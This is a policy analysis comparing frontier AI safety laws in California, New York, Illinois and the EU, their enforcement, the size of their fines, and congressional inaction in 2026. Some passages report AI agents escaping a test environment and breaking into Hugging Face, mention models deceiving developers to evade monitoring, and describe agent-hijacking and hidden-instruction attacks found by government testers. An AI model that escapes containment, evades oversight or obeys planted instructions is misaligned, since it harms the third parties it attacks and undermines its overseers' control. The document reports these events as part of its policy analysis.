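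The texts also cover different dangers. All the American bills cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with little human supervision. The newer ones add loss of control. The European code adds large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights.

### The laws as they stand

| | California S.B. 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois S.B. 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
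|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| **Strictest duties apply to** | Models above 10²⁶ operations, if the developer's yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | Models above 10²⁵ operations, and smaller ones that the AI Office designates |
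| **Deadline for reporting an incident** | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Outside check** | Developer discloses whether it used one | Same as California | Independent audit every year | Outside evaluation for signatories of the Code, with two exceptions |
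| **Largest fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Enforcer** | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |

The text of S.B. 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to publish its framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. The law lets the developer choose how to address each subject. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the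 new version and the reasons for the change.

When it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. This requires more than most had been doing voluntarily, since only five of the sixteen companies in the White House study had published the results of their safety evaluations. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or whether it is following its framework, though a reasonable statement made in good faith is exempt.

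The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evading control.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators rewrite it. In her memorandum, she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The rewritten text, which she signed in March 2026, follows California's law on most points, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California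 Makeover* (2026). It also lowered the maximum fines, which were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones in the version that legislators passed in June 2025.

New York still goes further than California in some respects. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, point to the shorter deadline for reporting incidents and the new office's power to make rules. That power may let officials correct some details without another act of the legislature. Large developers will also have to file disclosure statements and help pay for supervision, according to a summary of the amending bill on the legislative tracking site BillTrack50. Illinois has similar requirements.

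The EU's Act imposes light documentation and copyright duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²³ operations, and adds four safety duties at 10²⁵. The Code sets the deadline for reporting an incident by the type of harm, so a single death requires a report whatever the total damage. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

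### The outside audit, bill by bill

The compulsory outside audit is the clearest example of a duty that most developers had not already taken on.

| Bill | What happened to the audit |
|---|---|
| California S.B. 53 | Legislators added it in July 2025 and removed it that September |
| New York RAISE Act | The first version had it; the signed version does not |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | The bill asks only for disclosure, as in California |
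| Michigan H.B. 4668 | The bill had it in mid-2026, but was far from final approval |
| Illinois S.B. 315 | Enacted in July 2026; audits begin in 2028 |

California legislators removed the audits, which would not have started until 2030. At the same time, according to an analysis for the State Assembly, they cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections (California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025)). They also removed the attorney general's power to change, by regulation, which developers the law covered.

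New York's audit clause met fierce opposition, according to CSIS. The bill's final text omits two other provisions, one that forbade developers to deploy a model that posed too great a risk and one that protected whistleblowers.

Illinois became the first state to require an independent audit of developers' compliance, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that legislators kept the requirement but clarified who could act as an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect company secrets. They made these changes to address concerns from Anthropic, the advocacy group Secure AI, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency. Legislators also postponed the start by a year and made clear that private citizens could not sue under the law. OpenAI supported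 the bill, although industry trade groups opposed it, according to da Costa in *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*.

The bill's text, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets out how an audit works:

1. The developer hires an auditor with expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
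2. The auditor sees everything reasonably necessary, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies.
3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any material failures and assesses the developer's internal controls.
4. Within 30 days the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

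This clause is much stronger than the auditing arrangement in the White House accord, which has no rules about who may audit or what they may see. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the clause doesn't stop the auditor from taking a job with the developer afterwards.

As under the accord, the audit measures a developer against standards the developer wrote, and the law doesn't require the auditor to say whether the framework was adequate or the model safe. A developer that refused to be audited would face a fine of at most $1 million for a first violation.

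### Tested practice or a limit set by companies

One way to read this history is that legislators waited until developers had found out what worked and then made it compulsory. The findings in S.B. 53 support this reading. They describe published frameworks as an existing best practice among the major developers, but add that not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail. Anthropic told legislators that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed. It also warned that without a law, competition could give companies growing reasons to weaken their safety and disclosure programmes.

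On this view, a modest law is valuable because it stops careful companies from lowering their safety standards and makes careless ones meet the same standards. It also lets legislators learn from each other. New York dropped an earlier clause on distilled models, which developers train on the output of larger ones. CSIS thinks legislators probably realised that the clause would miss a small model that was equally dangerous but made with a different technique.

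The other reading is that companies decided how much the law could require. Most of California's September 2025 amendments to S.B. 53 weakened it, removing the audit requirement and most of the fine. CSIS suspects a "lock-in effect", in which the less controversial final version became a benchmark and the bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly moved towards it. If so, the concessions made in California also shaped bills in other states.

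Three trade associations (the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet) still opposed S.B. 53 after the September amendments. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and wanted developers to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. They also objected to quarterly reports on internal use and to special whistleblower rules for one industry. The law kept the fine, the reports and the whistleblower rules, and it gives developers no correction period. Three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project, sponsored the bill, according to another California Legislature analysis.

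In Illinois the trade groups lost again, while Anthropic's concerns led to amendments and OpenAI supported the amended bill. This suggests that the leading developers' consent matters more than the wider industry's. The audit requirement passed once some of the companies it would cover had accepted it, as one would expect if those companies set the limit on what can pass. But legislators may simply have found a practical version, and worry about frontier AI had grown since California removed its audit clause. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill three months after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos.

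Whether the law prevents backsliding is a better test of the "tested practice" reading. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California and continued to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Two months later, with S.B. 53 in force, it removed the promise to pause from the voluntary policy. Even if that promise had been in the compliance framework, the law would have let Anthropic delete it if the company published the change and a justification within 30 days. S.B. 53 requires a company to follow its current framework and makes it much harder to drop a commitment without public notice, but the company can still legally drop one if it discloses the change.

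### Enforcement so far

Of the state laws, only California's was in force during 2026. By early December, no penalties under it were known, although a watchdog group called the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of violating it twice.

In February the group said that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards its framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work alone for long periods, and that this model had not demonstrated that ability. The dispute was over the meaning of a sentence OpenAI had written, and a company that can write its own legal duties has a strong incentive to word them loosely.

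The September complaint was simpler. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing the risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Outsiders can check whether a company has published a document much more easily than they can check a safeguard. But they can't take either complaint to court, because only the attorney general can sue under S.B. 53.

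The Hugging Face breach has led to much heavier litigation, mostly on other grounds. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology helped bring a suit against OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The complaint relies on California's computer crime law and on a separate statute, in force since January 2026, that rules out blaming the AI's autonomy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The plaintiffs want the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

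The state was also investigating OpenAI, and at the end of September Attorney General Rob Bonta served the company with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, adds that his department was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law.

On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. His office alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco's Superior Court (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*), calling the company a public nuisance and accusing it of deceptive safety claims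 (Scripps News, 2026, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*). He also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

Prosecutors have good reasons to use public nuisance and deception claims, which are much older than S.B. 53. S.B. 53 sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, whereas a court that finds a public nuisance can order the defendant to end it. S.B. 53 also states that its duties add to those under other laws, so Bonta can use both it and the older claims.

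OpenAI may not have had to report the breach under S.B. 53. Loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring is reportable without an injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, so lawyers could argue about both conditions. California's September 2025 amendments had narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause harm. A year later, that choice looks like a mistake, because an AI system breaking into another company is a warning that a reporting law should cover, even if no one is hurt.

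S.B. 53 could still matter in a case like this, because a developer's framework has to explain how it manages the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight, and the developer has to follow it. A published framework also gives a court something definite to compare with what the company did, which could help a claim of deception.

The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models only since 2 August 2026. The Commission took almost two years to fine the social network X under the EU's law on online platforms, so four months is too short to judge how it will use this new power.

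### Fines and the cost of delay

A company counts as a large developer under the state laws only if its revenue exceeds $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. California's largest fine for a violation is therefore less than one day's revenue for any large developer. The table shows how long two hypothetical companies would take to bring in revenue equal to the largest fine for a single violation.

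| | $500 million in yearly revenue | $10 billion in yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| **California, or a first violation in New York or Illinois** | 17.5 hours | 53 minutes |
| **A later violation in New York or Illinois** | 2.2 days | 2.6 hours |
| **European Union** | At least 11 days | 11 days |

If the larger company postponed a model for six weeks, as Anthropic did with training in November, and lost just 1% of its sales in that time, the delay would cost it about $11.5 million, not counting any advantage competitors gained. California's largest fine is $1 million, so paying it would be cheaper than the delay even if the state caught every violation. The EU could fine the same company up to $300 million, which could outweigh the cost of the delay if the Commission caught more than about one violation in 26.

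A prosecutor might find several violations in one release and seek a fine for each. Damage to the company's reputation could also cost it more than the fine, especially if a court found that it had lied about safety. Even so, the state fines are suited to inexpensive duties. Publishing a summary costs a large developer very little, so a fine of up to $1 million gives it a good reason to publish.

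The fines apply to a rushed release only if the developer's own framework required a delay. A company that wants to avoid both delays and fines can write a framework with no promise to wait. Larger fines alone would not change this, and might encourage developers to promise less. Legislators would also have to set some of the conditions under which a developer must hold a model back.

### What the laws leave out

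None of the three state laws lets an official stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos was consistent with its Seoul commitments, but CSIS notes that another company might have released the model for commercial reasons. The deployment ban that New York's legislators dropped from RAISE could have required companies to restrict such a model in that state.

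The public will also see little of what developers report. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk are exempt from California's public records law. Instead, the state will publish combined, anonymous information about incidents every year from 2027, and Illinois will do the same from 2029. There are good security reasons to keep some details secret, but if only half a dozen companies are covered and the report names none of them, customers can't tell which company had the accidents.

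The state laws contain almost nothing about discrimination or work. If employers used a frontier model that unfairly rejected 100,000 job applicants, this would not meet the definition of catastrophic risk, because the model would not have committed a serious crime, helped to build a weapon or evaded control. The definition also requires a single incident, so it excludes harm that accumulates one user at a time. S.B. 53 protects only whistleblowers whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents, although other California law protects employees who report violations more generally.

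The European rules count a serious violation of fundamental rights as an incident, so a developer may have to report harm that would never reach the American thresholds. But the Code leaves signatories a good deal of discretion over whether to assess discrimination before release.

American legislators have addressed some of these harms in other laws. An Illinois statute in force since January 2026, for example, bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers or applicants. Such laws mostly bind employers, though the developer of a frontier model usually knows more about its faults than an employer who buys access to it. The frontier laws don't require developers to look for bias or tell buyers about it.

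S.B. 53 gives unions one formal role. It reserves three seats for labour organisations in a 14-member group that would plan a public computing cluster for research but have no say over safety frameworks. Another three seats are for ethicists, consumer advocates and similar representatives. The group will be formed only if the legislature funds it, and will dissolve once it delivers its report.

Cities can't easily fill the gaps. S.B. 53 overrides local rules adopted since January 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, though California cities still have some room to act on discrimination or work. The Illinois bill goes further, reserving the regulation of frontier models to the state, so a city such as Chicago might not be able to impose even the duties the state left out.

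## Whether governments know enough and can act in time

Defenders of self-regulation argue that even if laws would be better than promises in principle, governments legislate too slowly to keep up with AI and understand too little about it to legislate well. This argument doesn't depend on trusting developers. The dates of existing laws are a good test of the claim about speed, and the work of public testing bodies is a test of the claim about knowledge.

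### How long the laws took

| | California S.B. 53 | EU rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| **First proposal** | January 2025 | April 2021, with no duties for these models |
| **First text with duties for their developers** | July 2025 | June 2023 |
| **Final approval** | September 2025 | June 2024 |
| **Duties start** | January 2026 | August 2025 |
| **Fines start** | January 2026 | August 2026 |
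| **From first text with duties to their start** | About 6 months | About 26 months |

The EU was slower partly because its Act covers far more than frontier AI and had to satisfy 27 governments. The European Commission had drafted it before ChatGPT existed, so legislators added the rules for general-purpose models halfway through. California had a head start because Senator Wiener had spent most of 2024 on S.B. 1047. California took almost two years, counting from that bill's introduction.

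Developers move faster than either legislature. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and its Astra models by September, at most seven months later. Anthropic gave selected users its Mythos model in April, and by 12 June, according to CSIS, the US government was restricting access to a second Anthropic model, Fable. A company that releases a major model every two to seven months would release roughly one to three in the six months California needed and four to thirteen in the 26 months the EU needed.

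One law can cover many models, so these numbers don't show that legislation is too slow. A duty to publish a safety framework, for example, applies to the thirteenth model as well as the first. Specific provisions do go out of date. S.B. 53 lists the incidents that developers must report, and the list may not cover OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, which happened less than a year after the governor signed the law. A company could fix a gap like that in its own policy within a week, while California's legislature has to pass an amendment.

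Officials also chose some of the delay. New York's legislators passed the RAISE Act about three months after its sponsors introduced it. The governor then took six months to sign it and insisted on a rewrite, and the law doesn't take effect until January 2027. Companies need some time to prepare, but a legislature that thought the danger was urgent could give them less.

Voluntary schemes have long timetables too. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had about nine months to publish their frameworks, and the signatories of the White House accord have four months to put minimum standards in place. California gave developers three months to prepare after the governor signed its law. A single developer can act much faster than a legislature, but developers that have to agree with one another may not.

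### Congress in the autumn of 2026

Congress is a better example for people who doubt that governments can act in time. In March 2026, Speaker Mike Johnson and four other Republican leaders said that "Congress must take action" on AI (House Judiciary Committee, 2026). In early June, Johnson said his colleagues had been working on a national framework "for well over a year" and that it was moving quickly (*Johnson Expects National AI Framework to Be Released Thursday*, Bloomberg Law, 2026). *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework* (Boudreaux, 2026) reports that no framework had left committee in either chamber by August. Six lawmakers from both parties had offered a proposal in June as a starting point, but the leaders of both parties responded coolly and said they wanted something more complete.

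In September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that AI could threaten human existence, and for a few days a law seemed close. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating it. One idea under discussion, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), was to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

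The talks ran into trouble almost immediately. On 11 September, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described a dispute over how far the bill should go. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed a light-touch approach and did not want a weak federal standard to override state laws. By the end of the month, Cruz and Klobuchar both said the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz, who chairs the committee, said it could not take up the bill until the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

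Two senators tried to avoid the usual process by asking for unanimous consent, which allows the Senate to pass a bill without a roll-call vote. The request fails if any senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, made the first attempt on 16 September with his AI Emergency Button Act. It would have required every advanced model sold in the United States to have a shutdown switch controlled by the company, not the government. Kennedy said in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) that a wider AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and unlikely in the lame duck session. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected to Kennedy's bill and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions (Anadolu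 Agency, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Paul instead proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI, and Kennedy replied that another study could delay action further.

Thirteen days later, Mark Warner made his request for the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, and Cruz objected. The bill would have required developers to provide early access to new models and to report safety incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger. Cruz had some reason to complain of haste, since the bill didn't yet have a number. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, one of its sponsors, asked whether companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at their shareholders' expense, according to Roll Call.

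The House did even less. A group of Democrats asked Johnson to postpone the autumn recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Johnson said he would call members back for a vote "if we had a solution", but that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to know the technology's details than the people building it (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). After lunch at the White House on 29 September, he promised "steady hands at the wheel" but did not promise legislation.

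### Slowness and unwillingness

A senator can object to a bill for any reason, so neither blocked bill is evidence that AI is too hard to regulate. The reasons politicians gave are more informative.

| Who | Reason for not acting, or for opposing a bill | Type of obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| **Rand Paul** | A kill-switch rule might cover ordinary software, and Congress should study the technology first | Knowledge and drafting |
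| **Mike Johnson** | Congress knows less than developers, developers disagree about guardrails, and China might catch up | Partly knowledge |
| **Ted Cruz** | Warner's bill gave officials too much power and left state laws in place | Who should decide |
| **Maria Cantwell** | The negotiators' approach was too light, and a weak federal law might override the states | How strict to be |
| **John Barrasso**, the Senate's second-ranking Republican | There was little time left, and the Senate had other priorities | Calendar |
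| **Donald Trump** | Fears of AI destroying humanity are a "hoax" | Unwillingness |

Paul's worry about medical software points to a real drafting problem, but the states have already dealt with it. The strictest duties in their laws apply only above computing and revenue thresholds that prescription-checking software would not reach. Congress could copy those thresholds or improve on them.

Johnson is right that most members of Congress know less about AI than the people who build it. They also know less about aircraft and medicines than the people who make them, and they regulate both by setting goals and leaving the details to specialised agencies. Congress reduced its own expertise in 1995, when it closed the Office of Technology Assessment, a staff of experts who had advised it on technical subjects for more than twenty years. If developers can't agree about guardrails, as Johnson says,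 that counts against self-regulation at least as much as against a law, because companies that disagree about the rules are unlikely to adopt strict common ones voluntarily, while Congress can settle the disagreement by voting.

Nor did Congress lack proposals. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes several bills with sponsors from both parties:

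- The FRONTIER Act would require published safety frameworks and override state laws on AI development for three years.
- A bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control.
- Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require a kill switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order a model's shutdown.

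Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced their bill a year earlier. In a letter obtained by Solender (2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*), they wrote that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" and asked congressional leaders for a vote.

Congress can act quickly when enough members want to. Solender notes that when the parties cooperate now, it is usually in response to a crisis, and one of his examples is the gun safety law of 2022. President Biden signed it 32 days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Congress had argued about guns for decades without passing a major law, but drafting this one took only about a month. This suggests that Congress might need a catastrophe before it acts. But the obstacle was a shortage of votes rather than a lack of time, and the same seems largely true of AI.

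President Trump's opposition made votes harder to find, because senators who expect a veto have less reason to spend months on a compromise. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and added that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. This second claim is hard to reconcile with the argument that government is incapable of regulating AI, because it implies that the government could control developers if it chose.

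A defender of self-regulation could reply that, whatever the cause of the delay, the public has no federal law, so promises are the only protection available. This is a good reason to obtain promises while Congress is deadlocked, but it isn't a reason to oppose a law, and it is particularly weak as one when it comes from people who are helping to cause the deadlock.

### The majority taking office in January 2027

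*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027 and argue that the rapid growth of AI demands action. Before the election, Lieu privately suggested to his party's leaders that a new House majority set up a bipartisan select committee on AI, Solender reports. Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants strong federal standards and independent testing. Lori Trahan has said that her FRONTIER Act should "just be the start".

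The new majority will have different priorities but face the same procedure. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Even a bill that moved as quickly as S.B. 53, which took a year from its introduction until its duties began, would not bind developers until about January 2028. A bill that depended on a new agency would probably take longer.

Committees can act sooner in one respect, because they don't need the president's signature to hold hearings or issue subpoenas. They could make developers hand over test results and internal warnings, which would reduce the ignorance Johnson complained about. This information would help legislators write a better bill, though subpoenas can't make a model safer by themselves.

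### What government testers can do

The main US federal testing body is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), originally called the US AI Safety Institute. Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute. Both employ technical specialists who test what models can do and whether their safeguards work, sometimes before release.

Some of their results suggest that government staff can find problems that a developer has missed. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent could have taken control of the agent's computer and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute reported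 more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI benefits from looking cooperative, but it had little reason to invent flaws in its own product.

CAISI has also tested models without their developer's help. In 2025 it evaluated the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download, and found that agents built on them were much more likely than agents built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working with. The most capable American models mostly stay on their developers' servers, so officials who want to examine one thoroughly before release have to ask the developer for access.

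CSIS reports that after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, CAISI agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, adding to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. These agreements are voluntary, like the presidential order of June 2026, and CAISI has no power of its own to delay the release of a model that performs badly.

Government access to models for testing has been unreliable in Britain. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should be able to test models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of them had still not given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. Cooperation improved later that year, when the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but they described their findings as preliminary because they had limited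 time and resources.

Money is one of those limits. Britain committed £100 million in 2023 to the task force that became its institute. The US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute in the 2024 budget year, about what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent on federal lobbying in four months of 2026. These early figures are a poor guide to what the two bodies could spend in 2026, but they suggest that the American body was small in its first years because Congress gave it little money.

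A statute could remove the need for a developer's consent, which more money would not do. Hawley said in September that the administration was already doing some of the testing in his bill "informally", and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it". Warner's bill would have required access before release. Both proposals build on work that officials already know how to do, at least in part.

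Private auditors lack a settled testing method, and a statute would not give regulators one. If CAISI can't tell whether a model would evade human control, giving it the power to delay releases won't answer that question. But the developer may not know either, so the uncertainty is no reason to leave the decision with the company that profits from a release.

### The export directive of June 2026

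On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed his order inviting developers to share models voluntarily, the federal government issued an export control directive that barred non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and Fable. CSIS cites the directive, the June order and the testing agreements as signs that the administration's hands-off policy had limits. This compulsory rule came about two months after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, which is less time than most legislatures need to hold hearings.

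The government could move so fast because Congress had long ago given the executive branch authority to control exports of sensitive technology, and officials can apply that authority to a new product without a new statute. The same method could work for safety. Passing a law that lets an agency require tests or suspend a release would take years, but the agency could then apply that power to each new model in weeks.

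But the directive is a poor model for what such an agency should do. It restricted access by citizenship, which is a weak guide to who is dangerous. An American criminal could still have used the models if Anthropic gave him access, while a British security researcher could not. A rule about who may use a model also doesn't correct a fault in the model itself, such as a tendency to break out of its test environment. Officials can act quickly by using a tool designed for another purpose, but it may not fit the problem.

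The rule was also issued so quickly that unions, rights groups and foreign customers had no chance to comment on it, even though it affected who could use two of the most capable models in the world. An emergency can justify skipping consultation for a short time. A statute on frontier AI could let an agency act first, then require it to publish its reasons, hear objections and let the restriction lapse unless the agency could defend it.

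### The state sponsors ask developers to go first

Some of the best evidence for the argument about speed comes from people who favour regulation. On 3 September 2026, five sponsors of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois called on developers to negotiate a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, or MAP Framework. Developers would limit the pace of their work until safety research had caught up, and independent outsiders would verify that they complied. Bores and colleagues wrote that such coordinated action was "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe.

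This is a striking admission from legislators who had spent years passing laws on the subject and had seen how long that takes. Two of their three laws had not yet taken effect. None of the three lets officials slow a developer down, so the sponsors were asking companies for something their laws could not require.

The sponsors also said that they did not see the framework as a replacement for "robust actions" by states, Congress or international bodies. Asking for laws is consistent with calling private coordination the only mechanism likely to work if the two apply to different periods. Developers could start limiting their pace at once, and governments could later make the limits binding on companies that had refused to join or wanted to leave. The sponsors doubted other mechanisms because they thought AI would probably outpace the "current speed of government action", which leaves open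 whether governments could speed up.

The sponsors' request has the usual weaknesses of a voluntary scheme. Their statement calls for developers to act immediately, but it includes no deadline or penalty. The sponsors also leave unions, rights groups and the public out of the negotiation, so developers would decide among themselves how much risk was acceptable while safety research caught up. The sponsors do ask for outside verification, which would make cheating harder, but they don't say who would do it.

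Developers' first responses were encouraging. Nine days after the statement, Dario Amodei published a proposal for companies to jointly limit the pace of progress, and Phifer reports that the four biggest developers endorsed slowing down. But the accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September requires only internal controls and auditors, and has no terms on pace. No other developer joined Anthropic when it delayed training its next model in November.
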